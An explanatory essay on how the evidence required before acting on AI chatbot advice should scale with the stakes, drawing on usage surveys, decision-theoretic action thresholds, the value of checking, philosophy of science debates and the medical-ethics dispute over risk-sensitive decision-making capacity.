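# How much evidence to require before relying on AI advice, and how it should rise with the stakes

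## What does it mean to require evidence before relying on AI advice?

AI advice is a recommendation from an AI system about what a person or an institution should believe or do. The most familiar source today is the chatbot, a general-purpose program that answers questions about a rash, a lease or a marriage equally fluently. Requiring evidence before relying on its advice means not acting on it until something other than the advice itself gives reason to think it is right. The evidence might be the system's record in tests, the approval of a body that examined it, or the leaflet in the medicine box. People already require evidence from human advisers. They will take a stranger's word about a restaurant but not about a lump in the breast. With AI, the question is how much more evidence to require as the harm from an error increases, and whether the requirement should also depend on how much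 the decision belongs to the person's own life.

Many people already take AI advice. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 for *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) and found that 34% use chatbots for at least one health reason and 25% use them to work out what is causing their symptoms. In the UK, JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026) reports that 233 of 1,428 people with a recent legal dispute had discussed it with a chatbot. Using AI for financial guidance is a little less common. Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, written for the polling firm Gallup, reports that 18% of US adults who had sought financial guidance in the past year had used AI for it, or roughly one in seven of all US adults.

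The stakes of the questions people ask AI vary widely. Someone with hay fever asks which antihistamine causes the least drowsiness. Someone who takes a blood thinner to prevent clots asks whether to stop it before having a tooth out. Someone else asks whether to give up a career to care for an ageing parent.

### Advice and reliance

In all these cases the chatbot answers and the person decides. By contrast, bank software that blocks a card payment before any employee has looked at it makes the decision itself. Researchers often model advice as a "judge-advisor system", which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes in its review of 22 studies of people deciding with AI help. The human is the judge and the AI is the adviser, so someone can always refuse the recommendation before it has any effect.

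In practice, the line between advising and deciding can blur. An official who has ninety seconds per file and signs whatever the software proposes makes the decision in name only. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) count both adopting a wrong output and delegating to a system when one shouldn't as over-reliance.

Advice also differs from plain information, though a chatbot may supply both in one paragraph. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, counted requests from people asking what they themselves should do and excluded general requests for facts or opinions. It found that roughly 6% of sampled conversations met that definition. The antihistamine question is a borderline case because the person asks for a fact but means to buy whatever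 the answer names.

A person relies on advice when they act on it without having enough reasons of their own to act that way. A hay fever sufferer who buys the brand of antihistamine a chatbot recommends has relied on it, but a pharmacist who asks the same chatbot about antihistamines and reads what she already knew has not. Agreement with an AI therefore doesn't establish reliance, because the person may have reached the same answer separately.

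It is also a mistake to infer reliance from trust, because trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour, and people often have one without the other. Only 3% of US adults told Gallup they have a great deal of confidence in AI as a source of financial guidance, which is surprisingly low given how many use it. People can rely on something they distrust because it is free, quick or the only option they have.

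It is harder to establish how often people who use AI advice rely on it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which participants talked for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, then one of the most popular chatbot models. Two to three weeks later, about 75% said they had followed its advice. That figure probably overstates reliance in the strict sense, because participants reported it themselves and some must have been inclined already to do what the chatbot advised.

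Relying on an adviser need not mean giving up one's own judgement. Lange (2025) argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that an AI's output should be one weighty reason among the user's others. For AI, he rejects preemptionism, the view that a reliable authority's verdict should replace a person's own reasons. Preemptionists argue that if the authority is right more often than you are, adding your own reasoning can only make the result worse. Lange's best point against this is that the adviser may not know what the user knows. A patient asking about her blood thinner, for example, may have had a clot last month and not thought to mention it. On Lange's account, she can still rely on the advice so long as her other reasons would not have been enough by themselves to settle what she does.

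### A good adviser, proof that it is good, and a check of the answer

Suppose a doctor says that chatbots "aren't ready" to advise on blood thinners. She may mean that they get too many such questions wrong. In that case she is applying a competence standard, which sets how good an adviser must be before anyone should rely on its advice about a given decision. Or she may think they are probably quite good by now but that nobody has demonstrated it. Then she is applying an evidence standard, which sets how well someone must show that the adviser, or the particular answer, is good enough.

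An AI system can be competent without anyone having evidence that it is, and a thoroughly tested system can be mediocre. Suppose two systems made no errors in testing, one over 20 questions and the other over 2,000. They may be equally good, but the evidence for the second is stronger. If the test questions resemble the ones people will really ask, a clean run of 20 is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true error rate of nearly 14%, while a clean run of 2,000 lowers that ceiling to about 0.15%. Raising the evidence standard means requiring a longer run, while raising the competence standard means requiring a lower error rate, however long the run. A long dispute in medical ethics over decision-making capacity depends partly on the same distinction. Capacity here means the abilities a patient needs for her decision about treatment to be binding on others.

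A user can avoid both demands by checking the particular answer. A friend who is guessing where you left your keys needs no credentials, because you can go and look. Checkability is how easily and reliably a person can verify an answer without trusting the adviser who gave it. Even a poor adviser is worth consulting when checkability is high. When it is low, the user has to rely on whatever evidence exists about the adviser in general.

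Lange's own rule for deferring to AI uses evidence about both the system's record and the particular answer. A user should defer by default to a system that has earned the status of an authority, but should hold back if the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system, or if the system shows systematic bias or recurring errors. She should also hold back if she has grounds to doubt the particular answer, either because a comparably reliable authority disagrees or because she has evidence the system plausibly did not consider. The rule is sensible but hard to apply, because users seldom know what domain anyone has validated a chatbot for.

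### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. To separate them, experimenters usually ask a person for an answer, show her the AI's, and then let her revise. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the possible results, using a scheme from Schemmer and colleagues. If the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, keeping her answer is correct self-reliance and changing it is over-reliance. If she was wrong at first and the AI was right, she either takes the advice or keeps her answer, which is under-reliance.

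Even people who are doing well make both errors. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with help from two AI systems, the teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to gain from the AI and let it mislead them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. The second rate rose above 10% when both systems gave the same wrong answer, which can look a lot like confirmation.

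This measure misses cases that matter for chatbots, because it counts over-reliance only when the person started with a correct answer and gave it up. Many people who ask a chatbot about a blood thinner have no answer of their own, and following bad advice harms them just the same. The plainer definition of over-reliance, following wrong advice, includes them.

The stakes of a decision therefore consist of what is lost if the person follows wrong advice and what is lost if she ignores right advice. The relative size of these losses sets the action threshold, which is how likely the advice must be to be right before following it is better than ignoring it.

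Following wrong advice and rejecting correct advice can both cause serious losses, but *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) makes a case for giving more weight to the first, based on India's community health workers. A worker who rejects a chatbot's correct answer falls back on her training, her supervisors and her peers, so the chatbot has only failed to help. If she acts on an incorrect answer, she may give a patient the wrong dose.

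That is convincing for her because she has a decent fallback, but much less so for someone with no supervisor to ring. According to KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a poll by a US health policy organisation, one in five of those who use AI for health give the cost of care or difficulty getting it as a major reason. Anthropic's researchers also found users who said they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. Without the chatbot, these people may have to guess. A rule that keeps good advice from them does them harm, and nobody will record that harm as an AI error.

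### How the three questions differ

A wrong answer about antihistamines usually means a drowsy afternoon and the price of a packet. The consequences are much more serious if the person drives a lorry, so the stakes depend on who is asking as well as on the topic. Stopping a blood thinner before a tooth extraction can allow a clot to form and cause a stroke, while continuing it makes the socket bleed for longer, which a dentist can usually control. The balance depends on the drug, the reason for the prescription and the kind of extraction. A patient may have a stroke because she followed bad advice to stop, or because she ignored good advice to continue. Someone who leaves a career to be with a parent loses income, pension and perhaps the chance to return, but someone who stays may miss the last years in which the parent could have enjoyed their company.

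The hay fever sufferer can check the answer by reading the label, asking a pharmacist or trying a tablet on a free evening. The patient on a blood thinner cannot safely experiment, and a general web page may mislead her about her own case. But the dentist or the prescribing doctor can settle the question, which takes a phone call and some waiting if she has a doctor to call.

The carer can't settle the career question with a phone call. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that life choices lack clear benchmarks for a correct answer, which makes over-reliance harder to detect in those choices and possibly more consequential. Even ten years later, she will know how one path turned out and can only guess at the other. She can check some facts, such as what leave her employer owes her and what home care would cost, but she could get those right and still have most of the decision left to make.

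The rest depends on what she values. Nearly everyone who asks about drowsiness wants the same thing. People asking about the blood thinner may differ in how much they fear a stroke compared with a bleed, but most would accept a doctor's account of which risk is worse. Two people with the same job, the same savings and an equally ill parent could reasonably make opposite decisions about the career, and an adviser who knew every fact about them would still have to know what they cared about. So although the stakes are high in both of the harder cases, more evidence about the adviser would help a great deal with the blood thinner, while it is much less clear what such evidence would be about when the question is whether to give up a career.

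### Who sets the standard

Users set a standard of evidence, if only by default, every time they decide whether to act on AI advice. They know their own circumstances and bear much of the loss if the advice is wrong, but they can't test a chatbot on thousands of questions.

Developers can require evidence before people rely on AI advice, and they also influence which questions the system will answer. Anthropic states that Claude is not designed to provide medical guidance or professional care and that it recommends human help in high-stakes settings. The company also plans evaluations for those domains. But a developer sees only the conversation and rarely learns what the person did next. It also has a product to sell and can change its standards without any public decision. Etkin and Joralemon, in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Patients Are Seeking Illicit Drug Advice from AI*, note that the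 share of AI responses with medical disclaimers fell from an average of 26% in 2022 to under 1% in 2025.

Professions set standards for their own members. For example, guidelines in addiction medicine recommend that clinicians counsel patients on safer drug use, and malpractice law enforces the duty of care. A chatbot holds no licence, so those standards do not apply to it. Courts may fill some of this gap after harm has occurred. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a US court declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech and let a product liability claim proceed, but Etkin and Joralemon found no court that had yet said what a reasonable AI system must do.

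Legislators and regulators can act beforehand, but so far they have done so only in some areas. One California statute requires protocols on suicide risk for "companion" chatbots, and another bars non-physicians from implying that they hold a medical licence. The Legal Services Board, which oversees legal regulators in England and Wales, describes a wider gap in *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services*. Someone who takes a legal problem to an AI tool may lack the professional oversight and complaints process that protect a regulated solicitor's clients. General consumer and data protection law may apply in theory, but its drafters did not have AI-generated legal advice in mind.

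## Why would higher stakes call for more evidence?

Most people would want to be surer of an answer about a blood thinner than of one about hay fever tablets. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, mostly supports this. If bad advice would do much more harm than good advice would do good, the advice must be more likely to be right before it makes sense to act on it. If the possible harm and benefit are both large, the advice need not be any more likely to be right than it would for a minor decision, but checking it is worth more effort.

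### How likely the advice must be to be right

Suppose that following right advice leaves a person better off by B than ignoring it would, and that following wrong advice leaves her worse off by L. Both amounts depend on what she would do otherwise, which might be to ring a pharmacist or to guess. If the advice has a probability p of being right, following it gains her pB on average and loses her (1 − p)L. Following is better than ignoring when pB is larger than (1 − p)L, which rearranges to:

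p > L/(L + B)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. When a mistake costs as much as good advice gains, L/B is 1 and the threshold is 0.5, so she should follow any advice that is more likely right than wrong. When a mistake costs nine times as much, the threshold is 0.9. When it costs 999 times as much, the threshold is 0.999, and an adviser that errs once in 500 answers is not good enough. (Showing that an adviser is good enough would take thousands of test questions.)

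Serious matters can also have very low thresholds. Suppose a chatbot tells a man with chest pain to call an ambulance. If it is right, the call may save his life, and if it is wrong, he has wasted an evening and a crew's time. If the benefit B is 99 times the loss L, the threshold is 0.01, so he should call even if the chatbot is probably wrong.

Pauker and Kassirer introduced this calculation to medicine in the 1970s to work out how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it, when no further test is available. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives Pauker and Kassirer's answer as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. This is the formula above with H in place of L.

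Djulbegovic and colleagues add the patient's own values. In their model, a patient who has had a clot should stay on a blood thinner if her risk of another clot without the drug exceeds the drug's risk of harm divided by the share of clots it prevents. With made-up figures of a 2% risk of a serious bleed and 80% of clots prevented, the threshold is a 2.5% risk of another clot. If she minds a bleed twice as much as a clot, the threshold doubles to 5%. Two patients with a 4% risk could therefore reasonably make different choices. Djulbegovic and colleagues admit that clinicians have not used the original model much, because its thresholds have looked implausibly far from the ones doctors act on.

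Multiplying both B and L by 1,000 makes the threshold 1,000L/(1,000L + 1,000B), which still equals L/(L + B). So increasing both by the same factor does not by itself raise the probability needed. Jeffrey (1956) made the same observation about ratios in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, but added a caveat about money. A bet that is good for someone of moderate means at $1 against $1 may be a bad one at $1,000 against $1,000, because losing the larger sum would hurt more than winning it would help.

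The caveat can make a big difference. Economists often assume that people care about percentage changes in their wealth. If so, someone with £120,000 who stands to gain or lose £100 has a threshold barely above 0.5. If she stands to gain or lose £100,000, her threshold is about 0.75, because the loss would leave her with a sixth of her money while the gain would less than double it. Weatherson (2024), in *Knowledge*, concludes that high-stakes choices almost always need long odds too. So the common intuition that bigger decisions need surer advice is usually right, but only because big losses tend to matter more to the person than the gains they are weighed against.

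### What a check is worth

Suppose she can find out for certain, before acting, whether the advice is right. She will then follow it only when it is right, which gains her pB on average. Without the check, she can either follow the advice, for an average of pB − (1 − p)L, or ignore it, for nothing. The check is worth the difference between pB and the better of those two options:

worth of a perfect check = the smaller of (1 − p)L and pB

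If she would otherwise have followed the advice, the check saves her the expected loss from following wrong advice. If she would otherwise have ignored it, the check lets her get a gain she would have missed. If B and L are both 1,000 times larger, the check is worth 1,000 times as much, although the threshold stays the same.

Suppose two people ask a chatbot which of two ways of being taxed would cost them less. It advises both to switch, and p is 0.98 in each case. A part-time piano teacher will save £100 if the advice is right and lose £100 if it is wrong. A woman selling her company will save or lose £100,000. Leaving aside the caveat about money, both have a threshold of 0.5 and should follow the advice if they can't check it. But certainty is worth only £2 to the piano teacher and £2,000 to the seller. Paying an accountant £300 to settle the question is therefore worthwhile for the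 seller but not for the piano teacher, even though the chatbot is equally reliable for both.

| Gain if right | Loss if wrong | Action threshold | Best choice without a check, at p = 0.98 | Worth of a perfect check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | £100 | 0.5 | Follow | £2 |
| £100,000 | £100,000 | 0.5 | Follow | £2,000 |
| £100 | £900 | 0.9 | Follow | £18 |
| £100 | £99,900 | 0.999 | Ignore | £98 |

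In the last row, certainty is worth only £98, even though a mistake would cost nearly £100,000, because she can avoid the whole loss for free by not switching. A check can gain her at most the £100 saving. When the possible loss is large and the possible gain is small, it is usually better to decline than to investigate.

Real checks also make mistakes. Suppose she asks a second adviser who is right 95% of the time and whose errors are independent of the chatbot's. If he agrees with the chatbot, the probability that its advice is right rises from 0.98 to about 0.9989. If he disagrees, it falls to about 0.72. His opinion is useful if her threshold is 0.9, because his disagreement would lead her to reject the advice. It is worth nothing to her if his answer can't change her decision, which is the case at a threshold of 0.5, where she should follow the advice either way even if £100,000 is at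 stake, and at 0.999, where she should ignore it either way. Large stakes therefore justify better checks as well as more expensive ones.

Information has value only if it can change a decision, a principle that goes back to work by Howard in 1966. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) applies similar reasoning to medical tests. A doctor should test for a disease only when its probability lies between two thresholds, where the result could change what she does. Below the lower threshold she should neither test nor treat, and above the upper one she should treat without testing.

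Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, use the principle to decide when AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, should check what they have stored. An agent with a customer's address from sixty days ago can send printed documents there without asking, but should confirm the address before sending something valuable. As the harm from an error rises and all else stays the same, the best policy can change from going ahead to checking, and then to declining without a check because no available check is good enough. In a simulation, their program recalculated after every result whether another check was worthwhile. It spent about a third less on checking than a fixed policy with the same information. Neither approved a harmful action, but both were cautious and approved fewer than half of the proposed actions.

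A good adviser can make people check less, sometimes with worse results. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) analyses this mathematically, separating the quality of the final decision from the cost of gathering information for it. Suppose someone must choose between two options, and the wrong one will cost her £1,000. She has no idea which is right, so guessing would cost her £500 on average. Instead, she pays an accountant £300 and always chooses correctly. Then she gets a free chatbot that is right 80% of the time. Following it costs her £200 on average, so she stops paying the accountant. She is £100 better off on average, but she now chooses wrongly one time in five. That may be sensible when the money is her own, but it is much harder to defend when a benefits office saves the £300 and the claimant bears the £1,000 loss.

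The Learned Hand formula in US negligence law closely resembles the formula for a check. Under it, a party is negligent if it omits a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. For someone who would otherwise follow the advice, that product is (1 − p)L. Htin applies the formula to AI in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*. Htin's hardest case is a hospital system that finds tumours from patterns no human can see. A doctor can't verify its answer by eye, so the cost of the check is in effect infinite. The hospital then has to use whatever evidence already exists about the system to decide whether to rely on it.

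### Decisions that can't be undone, and decisions that can't wait

Wrong advice does less harm when a person can reverse the decision cheaply. Suppose the woman selling her company can cancel the tax switch within a month for £500, and will know by then whether it was a mistake. Wrong advice would then cost her £500 instead of £100,000, and the expected loss from following the advice unchecked would fall from £2,000 to £10. She could switch and use the first month as her check, whereas she would have to check beforehand if she couldn't cancel.

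Whether the harm can be reversed matters, not just whether the action can. A patient who stops taking a blood thinner can start again the next day, but she can't undo a stroke that happened overnight. Reversing a decision also helps only if someone notices the error in time.

Checking takes time, and the delay can cost money. Suppose the tax saving shrinks by £1,000 for every week the seller waits. Since the advice is 98% likely to be right, each week costs her £980 on average. A two-week wait for the accountant therefore costs £1,960, just under the £2,000 that certainty is worth. If he needs three weeks, waiting costs more than certainty is worth, so she should act on the chatbot's advice now.

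The common advice to delay irreversible decisions is good when waiting keeps both options open, as it does for someone wondering whether to sell a house in a steady market. It is bad advice for the man with chest pain. It also gives little help to the carer deciding whether to leave her job, because while she looks for better evidence, she loses months she could have spent with her parent.

### Who should weigh the cost of a mistake?

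In the examples so far, the person who would bear the loss has also decided how much evidence to require. Philosophers of science have debated since the 1950s whether the expert who supplies the answer should also consider how much harm a mistake could do.

Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) argues that scientists can't avoid making ethical judgements when they accept hypotheses. No evidence ever completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be very sure that a drug did not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but less sure that a batch of belt buckles had no defects. These examples are convincing, but they put little emphasis on the opposite mistake, rejecting a hypothesis that is true. In the threshold formula, the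 seriousness of one mistake matters only in comparison with the seriousness of the other. If patients would die without the drug, rejecting a safe batch would also be grave.

Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose a scientist tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor may want to give it to a child, and a vet may want to give it to a pet monkey. The evidence could be good enough for the monkey but not for the child, so no single verdict would suit both. Applying the strictest standard to everyone would be too strict for the vet. Jeffrey wanted the scientist to report a probability and let the doctor and the vet apply their own thresholds.

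Rudner had anticipated this objection. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.98 is accepting the hypothesis that it is 0.98, and must still decide whether the evidence for that hypothesis is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that it is not a scientist's job to accept hypotheses, including hypotheses about probabilities. But he conceded that his view had great difficulties. For example, physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them.

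The developer of a general-purpose chatbot is in a similar position to Jeffrey's scientist. The same answer about a drug may go to a student writing an essay and to a patient holding the bottle. A single threshold of evidence for drug questions would be too strict for the student or too lax for the patient. On Jeffrey's approach, the chatbot would attach a probability to each answer and let the user decide whether to act on it. That would be an improvement if the probabilities were accurate, but Rudner's objection then becomes a practical one, because somebody has to establish that they are. Wang and colleagues treat a model's stated confidence as one clue among several, on the grounds that models tend to be overconfident.

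Rudner's view of science is still disputed. In *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) argue that scientists can set standards of evidence without appealing to social values, and that bringing in those values would weaken their conclusions, partly by encouraging wishful thinking. But they distinguish deciding what the evidence supports from deciding what to do, and relying on advice is a decision about what to do. Someone who rejects Rudner's view can therefore still agree that the harm a mistake could do should affect how readily people act on an AI's answer.

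### Do stakes change what a person knows?

A related dispute is whether higher stakes can change whether a person knows something. *Pragmatic Encroachment* (Lloyd, 2026) gives the example of a host who has made two kinds of sandwich that look nearly identical and remembers that the one on the right is free of nuts. Most people would say she knows it. The question is whether she still knows it once a guest with a severe peanut allergy arrives.

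Stanley's influential book (2005) defends pragmatic encroachment, the view that what a person knows depends partly on what is at stake for her. On this view, the host may not know. The main argument is that if you know something, you can act on it. The host can't just hand over the sandwich, so she doesn't know. Evidentialists reply that her evidence is the same as it was that morning, and that only what she should do has changed.

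Both views have awkward consequences. If stakes affect knowledge, the host can lose her knowledge because someone rang the doorbell. Weatherson, who thinks a person's interests do affect what she knows, objects that his opponents must call some actions irrational even when the person knows they will turn out best.

Some defenders of encroachment also reject the slogan that higher stakes make it harder to know. In *Clarifying Pragmatic Encroachment*, Fantl and McGrath (2019) claim only that a difference in stakes sometimes affects whether someone knows something. Weatherson thinks what matters is the ratio of the possible loss to the possible gain. He imagines Darja, who can win $50 by giving the date of Franz Ferdinand's assassination and is allowed to look it up first. She remembers the date from a reliable book and very little is at stake, but she should still look it up because doing so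 takes almost no effort. Likewise, a chatbot user with a medicine label in her hand should check the chatbot's answer against the label, because she can do so just as easily.

Deciding whether to rely on advice doesn't require settling this dispute. An evidentialist and a believer in encroachment would both tell the host to check the sandwich, though they disagree about whether she knew what was in it before she looked.

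### Why p is not the chatbot's average accuracy

Here, p is the probability that a particular answer is right, given everything the user knows, so a chatbot's overall score on a test can be the wrong value to use. If nine in ten questions on a test were routine, a chatbot could score 98% by getting 99.9% of the routine questions and 81% of the unusual ones right. With a threshold of 0.9, a user should follow its answers to routine questions and ignore its answers to unusual ones. If she uses 98% as p for every question, she will follow them all.

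*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) uses a bridge to explain why averages can mislead even more than this. The pylons are the questions an AI system can answer reliably, and the planks between them sag more the longer they are. If spans of 2 metres and 8 metres alternate, the average span is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span she experiences is 6.8 metres. If she can tolerate only 6, she would wrongly conclude from the 5-metre average that the bridge is good enough. Doubling the number of pylons shortens every span, but she still spends 80% of her walk on the longer ones. If she could see the pylons, she could use the short spans and avoid the long ones. The model is very simplified, but it supports the practical point that a system too unreliable to follow blindly may still be useful to someone who can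 tell which of its answers to trust.

The value of p should also reflect what the user knows about her own case. Preemptionists would have her replace her own reasons with the system's verdict, so for them p is the system's reliability on questions of that kind. On Lange's alternative, the total evidence view, she adds the verdict to her own reasons, which can change p a great deal. Suppose a chatbot that is right 98% of the time tells the patient who hasn't mentioned her recent clot that she can safely stop her blood thinner. Before she takes the clot into account, the odds that the advice is right are 49 to 1. If a recent clot is twenty times as common among patients for whom this advice is wrong as among those for whom it is right, the odds fall to 49 to 20, and p falls from 0.98 to about 0.71.

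The preemptionist's best reply is that people are bad at making such adjustments. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) provides some support by modelling people who decide whether to take advice from a more accurate AI, and comparing them with a method that combines independent human and AI judgements. Even people who were poor at telling good advice from bad could do better than the combined method if they accepted the AI's advice freely, because they gained more from its greater accuracy than they lost from its occasional errors.

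However, that comparison measures accuracy, which treats following a wrong answer and rejecting a right one as equally bad. Suppose a user receives 1,000 answers from a chatbot that is right 98% of the time. She rejects 10 of the 20 wrong answers, but also 49 of the 980 right ones. If the two errors do equal harm, she should have followed every answer. But if following a wrong answer does more than 4.9 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, she is better off being sceptical. With a threshold of 0.9, where following a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as following a right one does good, she ends up better off than someone who followed every answer, even though she made more errors.

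## Does a riskier decision need a more competent adviser, or better proof of competence?

A patient with decision-making capacity can normally refuse any treatment, including one that would save her life. Since the early 1980s, medical ethicists have disagreed about whether a dangerous refusal takes more capacity than a harmless one. Some believe a patient must be better at understanding and weighing her options when more is at risk. Others believe the ability she needs stays the same, but doctors should look harder for evidence that she has it. The first view raises the standard of competence and the second raises the standard of evidence, though both concern a patient instead of an adviser.

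### A refused blood transfusion

The best-known English statement of the sliding scale comes from the Court of Appeal's *Re T* (1992). Miss T, who was about 20, was 34 weeks pregnant when she went into hospital with pneumonia, a few days after a road accident. Her mother was a fervent Jehovah's Witness, and committed Witnesses refuse blood transfusions. Miss T had never joined the faith. After some time alone with her mother, she unexpectedly told a nurse that she didn't want a transfusion.

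She said so again that night, when she was in labour and in pain and had taken several doses of a narcotic painkiller. A doctor told her that patients did not often need blood after a Caesarean and that the hospital could use other fluids, though these carried oxygen less well. She then signed a refusal form that nobody had read or explained to her. The baby was stillborn and Miss T went into intensive care, where the consultant would have given her blood at once if she had not refused it.

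Her father and her boyfriend went to court. In a late-night telephone call, the doctor told a judge that she had not been fully rational when she signed, and the judge allowed a transfusion. Two days later, the doctor reversed his evidence. The judge then found that she had been capable of refusing but had not meant to refuse blood if she would die without it, so the transfusion was still lawful. The Court of Appeal upheld the result. Lord Donaldson, the senior judge, thought there was plenty of evidence that she had been unfit to decide. He told doctors to consider whether a patient's capacity matches the gravity of her decision: "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required."

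He also reaffirmed that the law presumes every adult to have capacity, and that a patient who has it may refuse treatment for irrational reasons or for none. But he thought doubt about whether she has really exercised her right to choose should count in favour of preserving life. That last rule concerns evidence, because it covers what doctors should do when they aren't sure. Lord Donaldson had therefore raised both the ability and the evidence required, without distinguishing between them.

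### Why the threshold might rise with the risk

The idea predates 1992. People often credit it to the ethicist James Drane, who published articles on it in 1984 and 1985 with the slogan "The greater the risk, the stricter the standard". But Schöne-Seifert (2017), in *Patients' Decision-Making Competence*, traces it back further, including to a US presidential commission in 1982. The commission thought that when little depends on a decision, doctors could accept a lower level of capacity and also check less carefully whether the patient has it.

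Buchanan and Brock (1986), two philosophers who had worked on the commission's report, gave the view its most influential defence in *Deciding for Others*. They argued that the standard should depend partly on how much good or harm the patient can expect from acting on her choice. A patient would need only modest abilities to choose between two similar antibiotics, but much greater ones to choose to come off life support.

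They mainly argue that an assessment of capacity has to serve both the patient's self-determination and her welfare. If she is muddled about the antibiotics, she will come to little harm, so overruling her would disregard her wishes for almost no benefit, but if she is equally muddled about life support, she may die because of a misunderstanding. Drane made a related argument about two mistakes doctors can make: letting a patient decide when she lacks capacity, and overruling her when she has it. He thought that as the risk grows, the first mistake does more damage than the second, so doctors should be stricter in judging capacity.

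Supporters of risk-sensitive standards also challenge their opponents to say where a fixed threshold would go. A threshold high enough for refusing life support would stop many slightly confused people from choosing an antibiotic, while one low enough for the antibiotic would let some of them refuse life support without understanding what they are doing. This is a better argument than the appeal to balancing welfare and self-determination. Berens and Kim (2022), in *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, reviewed 41 publications on the dispute and found that 14 used the balancing argument, generally without explaining the balancing in detail.

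### Able to consent but unable to refuse

Suppose Joe has an early cancer that surgeons can remove in a safe and simple operation. He will probably be fine if he agrees to it, but he may die if he refuses. On a sliding scale, where riskier decisions require more ability, Joe could have the capacity to agree to the operation but not to refuse it.

Many critics think this makes no sense. The philosopher Mark Wicclair objected that Joe has to understand what will happen with the operation and without it, whichever way he decides. *The Inadequacy of Incompetence* (Culver and Gert, 1990) likewise treats two decisions as the same kind when they call for the same understanding. There is also a practical worry that asking Joe may be pointless. The surgeons will operate if he agrees, but if he refuses, they may declare that he lacks capacity and operate anyway.

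Supporters have answered this objection in several incompatible ways. Buchanan and Brock accepted that Joe might be able to consent but not refuse. Brock later added that consent and refusal come from different reasoning, so one could be sound and the other not. That may be true of the reasoning Joe ends up using, but capacity is supposed to be about what he can do before he decides.

Den Hartogh, who also supports a sliding scale, has a better reply. Doctors mostly recommend treatments that are good for their patients, so a refusal gives them more reason than an acceptance to investigate the patient's capacity. If they investigate and find that Joe can't understand his options, he lacked the capacity to consent as well. This explains why refusals get more attention even though the threshold for Joe is the same either way.

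The other main objection is that assessors may bring in their own values. Elyn Saks, a legal scholar, asked about the sliding scale, "who is to define harm?" In Miss T's case, Lord Donaldson thought her mother would have considered eternal salvation far more important than a longer life. To someone with those beliefs, accepting a blood transfusion is the dangerous choice. An assessor who doesn't share those beliefs will demand more ability from a patient who refuses the transfusion.

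Assessors admit that this happens. For *Difficult Capacity Cases* (2022), Kane, Ruck Keene and colleagues interviewed 26 psychiatrists who assess capacity in general hospitals. One was much more willing than many colleagues to find that patients had capacity, and thought this was probably because of a stronger belief in autonomy. Another described a woman with anorexia and difficulty swallowing. An assessor had found that she lacked the capacity to decide what to eat. A speech and language therapist then established that certain foods were less likely to choke her than staff had thought, and the psychiatrist found that she did have capacity. Staff had also given her more support in the meantime, but the psychiatrist considered the lower risk significant. If capacity is a fact about her mind, it is strange that new information about the food helped change the finding.

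Schöne-Seifert also worries about the opposite mistake. If the threshold falls as the risk falls, doctors can call severely disturbed patients autonomous as long as little can go wrong, which in practice often means as long as the patients agree with the doctor.

### Raising only the evidence

Wicclair and DeMarco, another critic of the sliding scale, proposed requiring the same ability for every decision but more evidence of it when the decision is riskier. Under this proposal, Joe needs the same understanding to refuse the operation as to accept it, but his doctors must be surer that he has it before they let him refuse.

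Berens and Kim found that 22 of the 41 publications argued that the required ability should rise with the risk, and some of these argued that the required evidence should rise too. Another 12 argued that only the evidence should rise, and 7 supported neither. The proposal to raise only the evidence seems to have developed as a reply to the sliding scale, because all 12 publications supporting it date from 1990 or later. None of the critics of risk-sensitive assessment directed their criticism at this proposal.

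Several authors wrote more than one of the 41 publications, so the totals are a poor guide to how many people hold each view. But authors' conclusions closely followed how they defined capacity. Of the 17 publications that let capacity depend partly on things outside the patient, such as risk, 16 supported raising the required ability as risk rises. None of the 9 that defined capacity purely by the patient's abilities did. Some of the dispute is therefore about what "capacity" means. "Joe lacks the capacity to refuse" can mean that he can't think the decision through, or that his doctors shouldn't act on his refusal. Risk clearly affects what his doctors should do, but it is much less clear how it could affect whether he can think the decision through.

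### The acrobat and the exam

Ian Wilks, who supports a threshold that rises with risk, argued by analogy that risk can affect competence itself. A moderately reliable acrobat might be competent to walk a tightrope with a net below but not without one. His skill is the same either way, so the difference must come from what happens if he falls.

Pugh (2024), in *Capacity, Autonomy, and Risk*, replies that being a competent tightrope walker includes getting across without serious injury, but being able to decide for yourself doesn't require deciding safely. Someone who understands what cigarettes do and smokes anyway has made her own decision, even if it is bad for her. This distinction seems right.

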